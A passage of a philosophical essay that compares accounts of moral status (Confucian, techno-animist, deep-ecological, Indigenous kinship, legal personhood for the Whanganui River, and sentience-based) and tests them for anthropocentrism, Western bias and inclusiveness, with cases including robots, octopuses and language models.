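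On this view, a wrong is a failure to perform one's role. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that someone humiliated by a colleague has a complaint that a bystander lacks, and that only an individual right can explain it. Kim prefers the example of a basketball player who fails to pass to an unmarked teammate. Everyone on the team can complain, and the unmarked player has no special claim to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly endangers Atlas, a humanoid robot built for search and rescue, lets down the team without violating any right of Atlas's.

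This makes it hard to say that Atlas has moral status, since the engineer wrongs the team and not the robot. Kim believes that robots can have moral status without rights, and he says that a team's goals must include a good life for the robot as well as for the human. That would be a reason to treat the robot well for its own sake. But he adds that, for now, any idea of a robot's good life has to depend on humans. Kicking Atlas to test its balance is probably compatible with its good life, because Atlas exists to extend human abilities. This is close to what Moosavi said about toasters, whose "good" is only their usefulness to us.

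Kim also argues that mistreating a robot degrades the person who does it. A rite expresses respect, and performing rites well helps to form a good character. Someone who kicks Atlas for fun damages his character, and the more closely we model robots on ourselves, the more we degrade ourselves by treating them with contempt. This is a plausible reason not to kick robots, but like Kant's argument about the old dog, it is based on the good of the people who might mistreat them.

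Kim admits that no existing robot has the mental and emotional capacities to take part in a rite. He thinks future robots could have them if functionalism is true, that is, if mental states are defined by their causes and effects. For readers who think a mind also needs consciousness, he points out that many Japanese people treat mountains as sacred, but honouring a mountain doesn't make it a participant in a rite.

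A critic might compare an unfeeling robot to the "village goody man", whom Confucius called a thief of virtue because he only went through the motions. Kim replies that this man's fault is hypocrisy, and that a robot need not pretend to have feelings. By that reasoning, many companion robots would be poor participants, because their makers design them to seem affectionate.

The *Analects* also contains a warning about animals. Zigong wanted to stop sacrificing a sheep at the ceremony for the new moon, and Confucius told him, "You love the sheep; I love the rite." The sheep's role in the rite was to be killed. Kim could answer that the sheep was not a participant because it wasn't observing the rite, but then rites do nothing to protect it. Confucians could also draw on the philosopher Mencius, who praised a king for sparing an ox on its way to sacrifice. The king couldn't bear the ox's terror,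 although he had a sheep killed in its place. A river can receive offerings but can't perform a role, so its status on Kim's account would be at most that of the sacred mountain.

The account passes the species swap, since a Martian or a robot that learned the rites could take part in them. Kim even allows a robot to have authority over humans if it is better at creating value for everyone involved, as when an algorithm directs the workers in a warehouse. But a robot whose good depends on human purposes would have no good to protect if no humans were left.

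Inclusiveness is the account's main weakness. Kim quotes the philosopher Jiwei Ci, who argues that people raised on Confucian ideas of family and kinship would be "ethically at sea" among strangers. Kim accepts that his model suits teams and families, and he relies on individual rights outside them. A newborn can't observe rites and a stray dog belongs to no team, so their moral status depends entirely on the theory of rights he uses there.

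The Confucian premises offer a real alternative to the self-contained individual, which helps answer the charge of Western bias. But Kim's objection that rights turn people into adversaries is too sweeping, because a child's right to food causes no quarrel in a family that feeds her. Other Confucians use the tradition differently. In *The Ubuntu Robot* (2022), Coeckelbergh describes how Qin Zhu and colleagues want robots that help their human teammates become more virtuous, which a robot could do without having moral status.

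### Spirits in machines

Kim suggests that holding a funeral for a pet implies that it has some status, and that rituals could bring robots into our company too. In Japan, the owners of AIBO robot dogs held funerals for them, including some Buddhist services. Writers often connect such practices with "techno-animism", the belief that spirits inhabit machines as well as trees and rocks. Puzio describes a version inspired by Shinto that doesn't separate matter from spirit, and thinks it could help people recognise non-human agency.

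Joi Ito, a technologist who calls himself "a Shinto", defends this view in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He says that in Shinto humans are not particularly special, and that spirits live in rocks, tools, homes and even empty spaces. He also quotes Osamu Tezuka, the creator of the cartoon robot Astro Boy, who said that the Japanese make no distinction between humans and the world around them. As an argument about moral status, the view needs two premises:

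1. Everything, including a robot, has a spirit.
2. We owe respect to whatever has a spirit, for its own sake.

Someone can believe the first premise without the second, as people who feared the tools that cast curses in old Japanese stories may have done. Even if both premises are true, a robot has no more status than a rock or a rice cooker unless some spirits matter more than others. Ito wants people to start thinking about what rights robots deserve, but if spirits are everywhere, their presence is no reason to start with robots.

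The funerals do little to support either premise. Puzio herself treats them as evidence of how fond the owners were of their robot dogs. An owner might also hold a funeral out of gratitude, as people do at the services that Japanese temples and shrines hold for broken sewing needles, and people don't take those services as evidence that needles can be wronged. American soldiers held a funeral for their robot Boomer without drawing on Shinto. Researchers would have to ask the mourners whether a funeral expressed a belief about the robot's spirit, and then whether they thought anyone could have wronged the robot.

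Scholars have also criticised the claim that an ancient Japanese religion explains Japanese attitudes to robots. The historian Toshio Kuroda argued in 1981 that Shinto did not exist as an independent religion for most of Japanese history and that the idea of it as Japan's indigenous faith is largely modern. Kureha noted that some writers credit Shinto and others Buddhism. Ito mixes the two by attributing the attitude to Shinto and then quoting Tezuka, who was talking about Buddhism. Ito also calls Shinto Japan's official religion, but Japan has had no official religion since it adopted its post-war constitution.

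Coeckelbergh mentions research by Selma Šabanović on how Japanese roboticists have both drawn on and shaped ideas about culture. If engineers present their robots as typically Japanese, the robots' popularity is poor evidence of an older tradition. Coeckelbergh also warns that Western writers on ubuntu risk a kind of "Africanism", a word he models on "orientalism", Edward Said's term for how Western writers turned the East into a simplified opposite of the West. A Japanese author can present the same simplified picture, and Ito's evidence is mostly cartoons, a conversation from the 1980s and a factory robot in a cap. In the survey by Ikari and colleagues, the Japanese participants were about as animistic as the American ones.

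Ito also suggests that Westerners fear robots because the West has a history of mass slavery, and that Japan never had slavery on an industrial scale. But during the Second World War, Japanese mines and factories used hundreds of thousands of Korean forced labourers. Even if everyone in charge believed that all things have spirits, this belief did not protect the workers.

As a doctrine, techno-animism does very well on the anthropocentrism test. An animal, a river or a robot would have a spirit whether or not anyone cared about it, and would still have one after the last man died. Techno-animism also avoids the Western division between persons and things, though replacing one stereotype with another is a poor way to correct Western bias. It easily includes all three beings but provides no way to choose between them, for instance when a town could save a river by scrapping the robots in a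 factory upstream.

### Deep ecology for a sex robot

Nancy Jecker combines Eastern philosophy with deep ecology to argue more directly that we can wrong a robot. She distinguishes accounts that base moral standing on a being's intrinsic properties from those that base it on human responses or on the values in relationships, and she develops the last kind. Her example is Samantha, a sex robot whose makers said that visitors had molested it at an electronics festival in 2017.

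Deep ecology is useful to her because Arne Næss described organisms as knots in a net. In his view, an organism would not be the same thing without its relations to others, just as a knot is nothing without the strings that meet in it. If robots that live closely with people are also knots in such a net, we can't describe what they are without including those people, and it becomes harder to treat the robots as mere tools.

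It doesn't follow that anyone can wrong them. A family home may be what it is because of the people who live there, but a burglar wrongs the family, not the house. Samantha is also an awkward example for a view about close relationships, since the visitors had just met it. Jecker would have to say either that the wrong lay in damaging the robot's relationship with someone else, which would give that person grounds for complaint, or that a brief encounter is enough, which would bring back the problems of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's account.

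Animals and rivers fit this approach better. Næss gave everything living an equal right to flourish, and he used "living" loosely enough to include rivers. A deep ecologist might therefore object to making Samantha at all, because of the mining and waste involved. Deep ecology is one of the least human-centred theories, but Jecker's argument applies it to robots that matter to *us*, so it is doubtful whether two robots on an abandoned space station would benefit.

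Næss had studied Gandhi closely and took ideas from him, so the combination gives less independent support from East and West than it may appear to.

### Making kin with machines

Before he wrote about Shinto, Joi Ito published "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto criticising the hope of solving the world's problems by computation. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) replied that Ito still put humans at the centre, because he praised guidelines for designing AI around human well-being. They propose a "circle of relationships" that would include AI. The four write that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing and that none of them speaks for their community, which is more careful than most writing on "the West" or "the Japanese". Three of them then argue from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought.

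The historian Noelani Arista begins with the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child. His parents buried him, and the first taro plant grew from his body. A second child was born later and named after him. The elder brother, as taro, has fed his people ever since. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, a paste of pounded taro, is on the table. Arista suggests that people should treat AI as they treat the land that feeds them, and she criticises the idea of AI as a tool or slave that increases only its developers' power and wealth. In her account, obligations are mutual, since the land supports people and they must keep it healthy.

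Kinship of this kind differs from moral status as Kantians understand it, because Hawaiians respect taro as their elder brother and also eat it. Kinship governs how people use their kin but doesn't forbid them to do so. A Hawaiian could therefore call a machine kin and still put it to work, as long as both sides benefited. Land fairly clearly benefits from good farming, but Arista doesn't explain how a machine could benefit from its work.

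The artist Archer Pechawis points out that Plains Cree grammar makes a flexible division between animate and inanimate things. A record player is animate but a record isn't, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Neither category is better, and both have a place in the circle of kinship. When Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, an expert on the language, whether Cree people would accept an AI as kin, Goulet at once explained how to address one, for instance as a younger sibling or an older sister. Goulet said he would accept one himself, "but with a proviso", adding that most people would treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild.

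Goulet's proviso adds a distinction that techno-animism lacks, because kinship involves different duties to different relatives. A person can count a river, a giraffe and an AI as kin without having the same duties to each. The drawback is that a person's duties to a being then depend on how the two are related. Jaworska and Tannenbaum would say that these are reasons of kinship and not of moral status, since a Martian outside the family wouldn't share them. Lewis and colleagues could answer that nobody is outside the family if everything is related, but the Martian's duties to such distant relatives may be weak.

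Other Native people disagreed with Pechawis more strongly. When he raised the idea at a dinner party in 2018, most of his guests, who came from several nations, opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that people had already developed AI as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Goulet thought many Cree would refuse to accept AIs as kin, and Pechawis agreed. Pechawis called his guests' worries valid but still believes that, according to Cree thought, these machines are our kin. He most fears powerful AIs that serve governments and corporations and act on the values behind the genocide of Indigenous peoples.

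The artist Suzanne Kite, who writes about Lakota thought, starts from her grandfather's view that stones are ancestors that see, know and speak, and that want to help people. She argues that because a computer contains metals and minerals, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines those materials came from. Ethical treatment of AI would then have to begin long before anyone switched it on. This might well mean building fewer machines, which is consistent with a defence of robots.

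However, the step from the parts to the whole is hasty, since a wall made of ancestral stones need not be another ancestor. Kite also says that in Lakota cosmology humans can draw out spirits but can't create them, so if a machine has a spirit, the spirit came from somewhere else. A company therefore can't raise its product's status by making it more charming, as it could under the social-relational account. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the machine had a spirit, and Kite considers it irrelevant to ask which beings qualify.

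All three versions treat animals and rivers as kin whether or not they resemble us, so they do well on the anthropocentrism test. The robot's place is less certain, though the paper gives reasons to include it. The accounts exclude almost nothing, and they do not rely on the usual Western philosophical picture of the individual. However, they have difficulty explaining why a non-believer should accept their premises. Someone who doubts that stones speak can still agree that mining harms people and rivers, but that harm is a reason to protect the people and rivers, not the stones.

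### The river in law

New Zealand's Parliament turned such a view into law for the Whanganui River. Māori communities along the river had protested and gone to court for more than a century. According to a digest of the Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, their complaints were largely about how the Crown gained control of the river, and included the removal of minerals and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power. In 1958 a judge dismissed their account of their identity with the river as "mere symbolism".

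New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises the Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea as "an indivisible and living whole", including its metaphysical elements, and makes it a legal person. Two people act as its "human face". The iwi (Māori peoples) with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown nominates the other. Officials who make certain decisions affecting the river must recognise and provide for its status, or at least have particular regard to it, but they keep their discretion. Unless it expressly provides otherwise, the Act doesn't change existing private property rights or anyone's rights to the water or the fish.

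Gerrard Albert, who negotiated for the Whanganui people, welcomed the settlement. He told the Whanganui Chronicle that they had always seen the river as "a single living being", and that those who act for it would have a legal duty to protect its health. The Act includes their saying "I am the River and the River is me".

The historian Miranda Johnson doubts that "person" is a good translation. In *The river is not a person* (The Immanent Frame, 2017), she writes that the Whanganui people whose records she has seen called the river an ancestor and a giver of life, but never a person. They also prayed beside it, feared it, travelled on it and asked for royalties from the tourist boats. The lawyers who drafted the Act took the idea of personhood from Christopher Stone, an American scholar who argued in 1972 that trees should have legal standing. Johnson regards the Act as a strategic compromise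 between Māori and the state. Tănăsescu's *Rights of Nature, Legal Personality, and Indigenous Philosophies* (2020) compares Ecuador's constitution with the New Zealand law on Te Urewera, a forest, and similarly calls Indigenous peoples' relation to rights of nature primarily strategic.

Āneta Rāwiri, who is of Whanganui descent, calls the Act a "partial recognition" of Whanganui law. According to her *Te Awa Tupua, Indigenous Law and Decolonisation* (2022), that law rests on *mouri*, a sacred life energy that people, animals, earth and water all share. It draws no line between animate and inanimate life. Under it, each thing has its own consciousness, and people are the junior relatives of the rest of the river's natural life. Rāwiri says decolonisation will be complete only when the river determines the decisions that affect it, instead of merely participating in them.

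Treating the river as a legal person therefore loses its seniority, because an ancestor has authority over its descendants, while a legal person only has rights alongside other legal persons, including the power company. It also loses some of the mutual obligation. The Act gives the river representatives who protect its interests, but in Rāwiri's account its people owe it generosity because it has always been generous to them. The practical gain for its people is that a judge who thinks the ancestor is merely symbolic must still hear the river's representatives.

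How much a community gains from legal personhood for its land depends more on the powers that come with it than on the label. In 2014, Te Urewera became the first natural feature in the world to be made a legal person, according to Mongabay's *As Maori heal through nature* (2024). It also stopped being a national park, a status that had shut the Tūhoe people out of decisions about their land. An interviewee told Mongabay that Tūhoe's management plan explicitly ends Western property rights there, whereas the Whanganui law preserves them.

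Whanganui law does better on the three tests than its translation into legal personhood. On Rāwiri's account, the river would keep its mouri if every human disappeared, while the legal person would have nobody left to act for it. Eels count as relatives, as the river does, though people may presumably still eat them. Rāwiri doesn't discuss robots, and kinship through the natural world gives no obvious place to one made in an overseas factory. Someone could include it by borrowing Kite's Lakota argument about stones, but that wouldn't be a Whanganui argument.

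The charge of Western bias fits the Act better than it fits Whanganui law, but critics can't examine that law's premises in full, as some philosophers would expect to. Rāwiri describes them only in outline, because Whanganui communities keep the full knowledge to their own experts. The communities have some reason for caution, since the judge in 1958 dismissed their account of the river. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, rejected the judge's approach in the 1990s.

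## A full assessment, and where the tests conflict

Whanganui law treats the river as a senior relative, whereas a sentience-based account gives it no moral status at all. It is easy to be strict with whichever theory one already dislikes. A critic can guard against this by taking every theory through the same steps:

1. State the ground exactly, with the argument for it.
2. List the verdicts on a fixed set of beings, including some on which everyone agrees.
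3. Run the tests for anthropocentrism, Western bias and inclusiveness.
4. For each failure, write down which version of the charge applies.
5. Decide whether to reject the account, revise it or merely use it with caution.

The fourth step matters because the word "anthropocentrism" can cover faults that differ greatly in seriousness. Tim Hayward's *Anthropocentrism: A Misunderstood Problem* (1997) distinguishes speciesism from human chauvinism, a disposition to define the relevant differences so that they always favour humans. It also distinguishes both from using human experience as a benchmark, which he thinks nobody can avoid. A critic can find speciesism in a theory's wording, but usually has to look for chauvinism in how the theory's defenders respond to evidence.

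The last step is to locate the fault. If the account's ground for moral status gives the wrong verdict on an agreed case, as promise-making does for babies, the critic should reject the account. If the fault is in a separate claim, the account's defenders can revise that claim, as Korsgaard did with Kant's view that animals are mere means. If the fault is only in how people apply the account, it is enough to apply it with caution.

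### Stating the ground

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, argues for the sentience-based account in three steps. First, he defines moral status so that only beings with interests can have it, since a being without interests has no "sake" for which anyone could act. Second, he argues that having interests is enough for moral status, because ignoring a being's interests altogether would be "a kind of bigotry". Third, he argues that all and only sentient beings have interests. A painting needs protection from vandals but doesn't experience what happens to it, and DeGrazia thinks the same is true of a plant that needs water.

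Most of the disagreement is about the third step, which DeGrazia admits he has not proved. If plants have interests, he relies on an argument by John Basl and Joseph Bowen that those interests matter little. But then plants might have a little moral status, and sentience would not be necessary for moral status.

A thought experiment by Chalmers gives the third step some support. In Ladak's description, a runaway train will kill one conscious human unless you divert it towards five "zombies", which behave exactly as humans do but experience nothing. Chalmers thinks you clearly should divert it, and most people in his informal polls agree. He is less sure when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies.

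Writers also use "sentience" for two different capacities. Veit and Browning, in *Defending Sentientism*, mean the capacity for positive or negative feelings, and so does DeGrazia, who includes satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, describes a broader view on which any felt experience is enough. Chalmers's Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, are sentient on the broader view. They are not sentient on DeGrazia's view unless they care about something, in which case he would expect them to feel satisfied or frustrated.

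Godfrey-Smith doubts that a creature with such a gap in its experience could behave much like a person. He takes the possibility more seriously for animals with simpler nervous systems, and for a time wondered whether insects were like this. An ant, for example, might smell its way home without minding anything that happened on the way. The verdicts below use the narrower definition because DeGrazia's argument depends on it.

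### Six verdicts

**An octopus** has moral status if it is sentient. In their review of Birch's work, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that he counts octopuses as "sentience candidates", meaning that the evidence makes their sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm them. He most trusts evidence that an animal weighs risks against opportunities. Hermit crabs, for example, weigh the voltage of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a chess program also weighs losing a bishop against controlling the board. Birch doesn't treat any single argument as decisive, so the verdict is that an octopus probably has moral status.

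**A human without consciousness** may still have the capacity to feel. Someone under anaesthetic does, and so keeps their moral status. But suppose somebody assaults the patient, who never finds out and feels no effects. Animal Ethics' *Dispelling common misconceptions about sentience-centered ethics* (2025) argues that sentience settles only *whom* we can harm. A separate theory of well-being has to explain how we can harm them. On such a theory, the assault could be a harm because it violates the patient's preferences.

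A patient may also be conscious without anyone realising it. Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors intubated her without sedation for months because they wrongly assumed she felt nothing. She had full moral status throughout, but doctors who accepted the sentience-based account could have made the same mistake.

A human who will never be conscious again has no moral status on this account. Animal Ethics accepts the reasoning behind this, since it sees nothing good in remaining a living body with no possibility of experience, but many families would disagree.

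**A river** has none either. *What is sentience?* classes mountains and machines with rocks as "mere objects", and ranks plants one step above them as living objects. A factory that poisons the river may still wrong the eels in it and the people who drink from it.

**A xenobot** is harder to classify as a living thing or an artefact, but a sentience theorist doesn't need to decide which it is. The original xenobots had no nervous system, and Animal Ethics thinks sponges are very likely not sentient because they lack one too. The verdict on xenobots might change if researchers added enough nerve cells, though nobody knows how many that would take. DeGrazia expects "bio-bots", robots that incorporate neural tissue, to be much more likely to become conscious than other robots.

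**A companion robot** such as Paro has no moral status, however much its owner loves it, because there is no good reason to think that it feels anything. What it is made of doesn't settle the matter. DeGrazia keeps an open mind about what materials can support consciousness, and imagines a robot that cares about getting a child to school on time and is frustrated when they are late. Such a robot would have moral status even without a sense of touch. It would be hard to recognize, because robots share no evolutionary history with us and have no nervous system to compare with ours.

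**A current language model** is the most uncertain case of the six. Ye says flatly that these systems are not conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient, and stress how little anyone knows about what consciousness is or how to test for it. Birch would count an AI system as a candidate if it had the features that certain theories of consciousness require. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised parts of a system can use it at once. Engineers can investigate whether a particular model works this way, but they can't tell us whether the theory is true.

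The model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence either way. It learned from human writing, which is full of people saying they are sad or in pain, so it could produce such sentences without feeling anything. A company can also train it to deny having feelings. Ye warns against attributing consciousness to a model because it talks fluently and against dismissing a machine because it isn't biological, but avoiding both mistakes doesn't settle whether the model is conscious.

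Even proof that the model is conscious would not settle its status on the narrower definition. Ladak mentions Michael Graziano's suggestion that the first conscious AIs might have experiences, such as seeing colours, without finding them pleasant or unpleasant. It would also be unclear which individual had the status, since one model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

The entry for the language model should therefore be "unknown" rather than "none". Birch would err on the side of attributing sentience, because he thinks treating an unfeeling thing as sentient usually does less harm than the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that what counts as cautious depends on what one most wants to avoid. Banning a kind of fishing is cautious if the main worry is hurting fish, but not if the main worry is restricting people's liberty without sufficient reason. A rule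 against deleting a language model might do little harm, while a rule against switching it off in an emergency could do a great deal.

### A human yardstick?

Some critics suspect that people arrived at sentience the same way they arrived at rationality, by noticing a trait of their own and drawing the boundary around whatever shared it. Animal Ethics replies that the criterion would still determine which beings count even if humans felt nothing. This is true, but a Kantian could say the same about reason, since a rational Martian would count even if humans were irrational. The reply shows that the criterion doesn't refer to humans, but leaves open whether people chose sentience *because* humans have it.

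Animal Ethics has a better argument, which is that sentience, unlike reasoning ability, determines who can be harmed or benefited. If so, there is a good reason to choose sentience that doesn't depend on favouring humans. This is DeGrazia's third step again, and anyone who thinks a tree can be harmed will reject it. But that disagreement is about whether trees can be harmed, and someone who thinks they can't need not be favouring humans.

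The account does well on the other checks for anthropocentrism. It implies that a Martian who suffers counts as much as a human with the same capacities, and that the last man wrongs the animals he kills, whether or not anyone recognises their status. The only anthropocentrism left is the kind Hayward considers unavoidable. He argues that people cannot give meaningful consideration to something that doesn't resemble human cases in any respect. For example, if someone claimed that gravel has a value unlike any that humans have recognised, nobody would know how to act on that claim.

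Sentience may be a ground for moral status that is free of speciesism, even if research into which animals are sentient is biased. Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich (2024) say in *Near and Dear?* that invertebrates make up more than 95 per cent of the animal kingdom, while research on animal welfare deals almost exclusively with vertebrates. They suggest that familiarity with some animals and disgust at others may partly explain this. The imbalance calls for caution in judging which animals are sentient, and for more experiments on invertebrates such as spiders.

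### Bentham, Singer and the Jains

The account's best-known defenders, Bentham and Singer, are Western, but other traditions also show concern for beings that feel. Buddhists and Jains taught people not to injure other living beings more than two thousand years before Bentham asked whether animals can suffer. They also had different reasons, including beliefs about rebirth and about how harming others affects the person who does it. Since they didn't get the idea from English utilitarians, their agreement is stronger support for the account than agreement from more Western philosophers would be.

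Indian Buddhists have generally not counted plants as sentient, but Jains traditionally do. Jains classify living things by how many senses they have, and the lowest class, which has only touch, includes plants and tiny beings with bodies of earth or water. A Jain can therefore accept that whatever feels has moral status and conclude that plants have it, as do innumerable beings in a river.

Replacing Singer's biology with the Jain version changes these verdicts but not the ground of moral status. The more distinctively modern premise is therefore the factual one, that feeling requires something like a nervous system. Independent evidence, such as the effects of anaesthetics and brain injuries, supports this premise, so it isn't merely a local habit of thought. But that evidence covers only the kinds of being we have been able to study.

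### Whom the account leaves out

The account gives the right answer in the agreed cases, since babies can feel and refrigerators can't. DeGrazia also assumes that sentient beings have more than token moral status. A canary's interest in flying, for example, outweighs someone's wish to keep a pretty bird in a cage.

Arndt and colleagues complain that ideas of welfare based on feelings give no guidance about most animal species, which scientists currently believe are not sentient. Meanwhile, insect farming is growing. They propose a standard of "integrity", roughly an animal's wholeness and proper functioning, for all species, and would keep welfare as the main standard for sentient ones. This would give a mealworm farmer some guidance. But a lettuce can also be whole or damaged, so integrity alone gives no reason to stop at animals, and they suggest extending the idea to habitats and ecosystems.

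Extending recognition widely can obscure differences among the things recognised. In *Recognizing Animals*, Martindale criticises David Schlosberg's theory, which calls for recognising animals, species and ecosystems alike. He thinks it overlooks what is distinctive about animals, namely that they have subjective experiences and pursue what seems good to them. For example, a deer can be frightened and a valley can't, though both may deserve protection.

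Even without such extensions, the account may include an enormous number of beings. Animal Ethics puts the number of insects in the world at about 10 quintillion and says that if only 0.01 per cent were sentient, there would be 100 quadrillion sentient insects. In fact, 0.01 per cent of 10 quintillion is one quadrillion, which is still more than 100,000 for every living human.

The permanently unconscious human is still the most serious objection to the sentience account. Someone who is certain that this patient has moral status could add a second ground, as Warren does, and keep sentience as a sufficient one. The account also needs a clearer definition of sentience to handle the Vulcan case, and caution in judging who can feel.

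### Three accounts compared

The same steps give these results for the sentience-based, social-relational and modal-relational accounts:

| | Sentience-based | Social-relational | Modal-relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | Passes, though the search for sentience favours animals like us | Fails, because human responses confer status | Mixed: species is irrelevant, but humans are the measure of friendship |
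| Western bias | Largely passes: Buddhists and Jains share the concern | Mixed: European sources, but no division between persons and things | Largely passes: an African premise, with some judgements from elsewhere |
| Inclusiveness | Mixed: everyone who feels counts, but a permanently unconscious human doesn't | Fails: a loved robot may count when an unmet stray doesn't | Mixed: strays count, but humans who can't commune rank lower |
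| Response | Define sentience and use with caution | Reject as a theory of what gives status, keep as a description of how people ascribe it | Revise the human measure |

The social-relational account does worst because, as Sætra objected, it makes human responses the source of moral status. A language model that millions of people confide in could then have a stronger claim to moral status than an octopus that nobody has ever seen. The fault is in the account's basic premise, so a small revision won't remove it.

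On Metz's modal-relational account, the unseen octopus counts if humans could share its aims and help it. A language model without feelings has no welfare to protect, so it doesn't count. A permanently unconscious human is a difficult case for him too, though his suggestion that even a dead body might belong to a "we" could give her a low status. The trouble Molefe found with the Martians arises because Metz uses *human* friendship as the measure. Metz could let friendship with any being count and keep the rest of his theory, but he would then need another way to rank humans who can't be friends with anyone.

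Counting the passes and failures in the table would be misleading, because some failures are more serious than others. Researchers can soon correct a neglect of spiders, but leaving out every stray animal that no one has met is a fault in the theory itself.

### When passing one test means failing another

People often grant moral status to animals that turn out to be like us, as the lawyers for the New York chimpanzees understood, and each time this happens, more beings are included. Plumwood (1998), in *Intentional Recognition and Reductive Rationality*, argued that this method is itself human-centred, because it considers other beings only to the extent that they resemble humans. She compared it to valuing members of an Aboriginal culture only to the extent that they resemble their white colonisers. In her view, valuing beings for being *unlike* us would be no better, because humans would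 still be the point of comparison.

Plumwood thought environmental philosophers were using consciousness in this way, as a scale that, "by no means accidentally", put humans at the top. But sonar and sensitivity to pheromones are not lesser degrees of a human ability. She was also scathing about the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, by her account, ranked dogs highest among animal minds because long association with humans had "civilised" them.

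This is a strong objection to ranking animals by how conscious they are. It is weaker against someone who asks only whether a bat can suffer, because answering that doesn't require ranking sonar. DeGrazia's position is somewhere in between. He finds it promising to reserve rights for persons, whose self-awareness lets them see their lives as a kind of story. Plumwood would answer that extra layers of thought don't make one human worthier of respect than another, especially if those thoughts are part of a plan to deceive someone.

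John Andrews read Plumwood as proposing a new criterion of moral worth, intentionality, which includes having aims. She replied that she was not, and that openness to the aims of other beings tests whether *we* are fit for ethical relationships, not whether they are. She asked what it could mean to rank yourself against a mountain, and wanted to avoid ranking kinds of being wherever possible, as a decent medical system tries to avoid having to choose between patients.

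Plumwood held that recognising "someone there" in a pig is at least partly a choice of framework, and added that "you don't 'prove' a stance, you choose to adopt it". That may be true of stances, but whether a pig is in pain doesn't depend on which one we choose. Her attitude would probably improve anyone who adopted it. A farmer choosing between raising pigs and mealworms would still need to know what each can suffer.

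Plumwood also did not want the circle of moral concern to shrink again. In *Integrating Ethical Frameworks for Animals, Humans, and Nature*, she credits mainstream animal ethics with contesting the assumption that mind and ethics belong only to humans. We can keep that achievement and answer much of her criticism by treating likeness to humans as evidence of moral status, not the basis for it. A chimpanzee's brain resembles ours, which is a reason to believe that it feels pain, but the pain is what matters morally. Unfortunately, this evidence is weakest for the beings least like us, such as octopuses and language models.

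The tests for Western bias and anthropocentrism can also conflict. Wiredu's view that the good is what promotes human interests comes from African philosophy. If a critic replaced Singer's premise with Wiredu's to make a theory less Western, pigs would lose their moral status and the theory would become more human-centred. If another critic then rejected Wiredu's premise as anthropocentric, that critic would in effect be telling an African philosopher to think more like the Routleys. The conflict is less severe if failing a test is only a reason to question a premise, since Singer and Wiredu would then both have to defend their views.

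A third conflict arises when people try to avoid cultural bias by accepting only what every tradition accepts. Suppose one tradition gives moral status to humans and animals, another to humans, animals and rivers, and a third to humans and their ancestors. The three agree only on humans. Adding a fourth tradition might shorten this list but couldn't lengthen it, because anything that even one tradition excludes is left out.

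Birch's framework shows how little such an agreement may contain. He builds it on the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, which he finds in all reasonable ethical views. Yet he counts Kant's view as reasonable, and Kant could accept a rule against tormenting dogs without believing we owe dogs anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong worry that Birch's approach sidelines traditions concerned with other things, such as obeying religious commandments or living in harmony with the Dao. They suggest forbidding gratuitous violations of *any* reasonable ethical view. A river might then gain some protection, but reasonable views can make opposite demands, and somebody would still have to decide which violations were gratuitous.

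### Can the tests be ranked?

No fixed ranking of the three tests seems to work. If avoiding anthropocentrism always came first, a theory that gave humans and rocks equal status would beat Metz's. If avoiding Western bias came first, a theory with authors from every continent would beat Bentham's even if it left out babies. And if including more beings came first, Floridi's information ethics would win, even though it includes rocks.

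A wrong verdict on an agreed case counts directly against a theory, whereas a suspicious origin is a reason to examine its arguments more closely. When the two conflict, a clear verdict should usually count for more, because we can be sure that a theory is wrong about babies without knowing anything about its author.

This priority depends on how good the agreement is, which the tests for bias can help assess. The judgement that babies matter survives because people with very different beliefs share it and because the baby has a great deal at stake. Metz relies on the judgement that infanticide is worse than late abortion, which has less support of this kind, so we should be more willing to give it up.

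### Testing the tests

The tests themselves draw on Western sources. A British campaigner coined "speciesism", and an Australian philosopher told the story of the last man. Hayward also notes a paradox in the wider criticism. Many ecological critics blame human-centredness on the detached, scientific way of looking at nature, even though science taught people that humans are not the centre of the universe. Neither the tests' origins nor this paradox refutes the criticism.

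All three tests, as used here, assume that ethics should establish which beings have moral status. Plumwood thought that looking for qualifications was already human-centred, and Kite considered the question irrelevant to Lakota thought. If we asked instead how to live well with the beings around us, we could still accuse somebody of anthropocentrism for treating a river as a human sewer, or of Western bias for ignoring the people who call it an ancestor. But the inclusiveness test would be much less useful, because there would be no list of beings with moral status to check. To that extent, the test belongs to one particular way of doing ethics. It would still have some use, since people who live with pigs still have to decide whether to eat them.

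A test for anthropocentrism also needs human judgement, because someone has to decide what to hold fixed when swapping one species for another. Hayward thinks that anyone who tried to remove every human reference would unknowingly project human values onto other beings. He also warns that condemning all anthropocentrism condemns legitimate human concerns and lets opponents dismiss the critics as misanthropes. He proposes criticising speciesism and human chauvinism instead, since people can correct these while still seeing the world as humans.

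The test for inclusiveness has the most trouble meeting its own standards. It starts from cases on which both sides agree, but both sides are human, and a believer in techno-animism might not even concede that the refrigerator lacks moral status. Critics may also be tempted to place every disputed being between the baby and the refrigerator according to which it resembles more, which is the extension by likeness that Plumwood criticised. They can partly correct for this by starting with a different case, such as a dog in a trap, and asking which other beings are like the dog in whatever makes its situation bad. The pig would then be an easy case and the permanently unconscious human a hard one.
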